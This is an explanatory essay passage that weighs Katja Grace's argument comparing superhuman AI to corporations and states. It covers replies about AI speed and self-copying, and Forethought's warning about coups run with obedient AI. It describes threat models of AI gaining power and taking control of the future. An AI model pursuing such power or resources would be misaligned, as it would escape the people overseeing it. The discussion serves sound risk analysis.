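1. Superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals.
2. Most goals they might have would lead to a future about as bad for people as an empty universe.
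3. Such systems could take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" in the argument. A corporation pursues goals and can do far more than any individual. Its goals don't match human values, and nobody knows how to make them match exactly. The steps seem to apply about as well as before, yet hardly anyone expects corporations to end humanity. They seek power and cause harm, but people and governments have mostly kept the harm within bounds. Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

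Grace suggests that corporations may be safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or consistent enough. AI may lack these weaknesses, but the argument for AI risk then has to include these differences and show that they would make AI dangerous. She considers the risk from AI a reasonable concern, but objects that the argument is missing this step.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, argues that a future AI might not share some of the limits on corporations. A corporation can do a huge task, such as designing a phone, if it can divide the task into pieces that people can handle. But it can't write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. A future AI could be numerous, very fast and exceptionally able at the same time.

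The earlier post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* quotes the AI researcher Luke Muehlhauser's argument that the brains in an organisation have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse. The post replies that organisations already own warehouses full of computers. This is a fair point, but it makes corporations a less reassuring comparison, because the more of its thinking a company does with AI, the fewer human weaknesses it has.

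Grace also doubts that greater intelligence is enough to gain power. Money, allies and a good reputation help too, and the cleverest people don't run the world. Grace adds that taking over the world would require an enormous amount of money and effort for nearly any goal. An AI that wanted to increase Amazon's market share would probably do better by selling more than by attacking people. This resembles Coase's reasoning about where a firm stops expanding. But the argument depends on how much money and effort expansion requires, and an AI that could copy itself and work much faster than people might need far less of both than any company has.

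### States as the better comparison

Some critics of Grace's argument think she chose the wrong organisations. The American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any corporation, and governments have a much worse record. They have built large stocks of nuclear weapons and come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power at home and brought disaster to millions. Governments are therefore at least as relevant as shops and carmakers to predicting what a very powerful organisation might do.

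Governments are also one reason corporations look manageable. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, and a government would probably stop a company that threatened to rival the state. Corporations may therefore behave well mainly because governments are more powerful than they are, so we can infer little from their behaviour about an AI system that no government could control.

The history of states is also partly encouraging, since no government has ever ruled the whole world or lasted forever. Other states have resisted those that tried to expand, and this limit would remain if governments used AI, as long as no country got too far ahead. But rulers have also depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers who might refuse to obey. Forethought warns that a small group could stage a coup and use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, which would remove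 most of that dependence.
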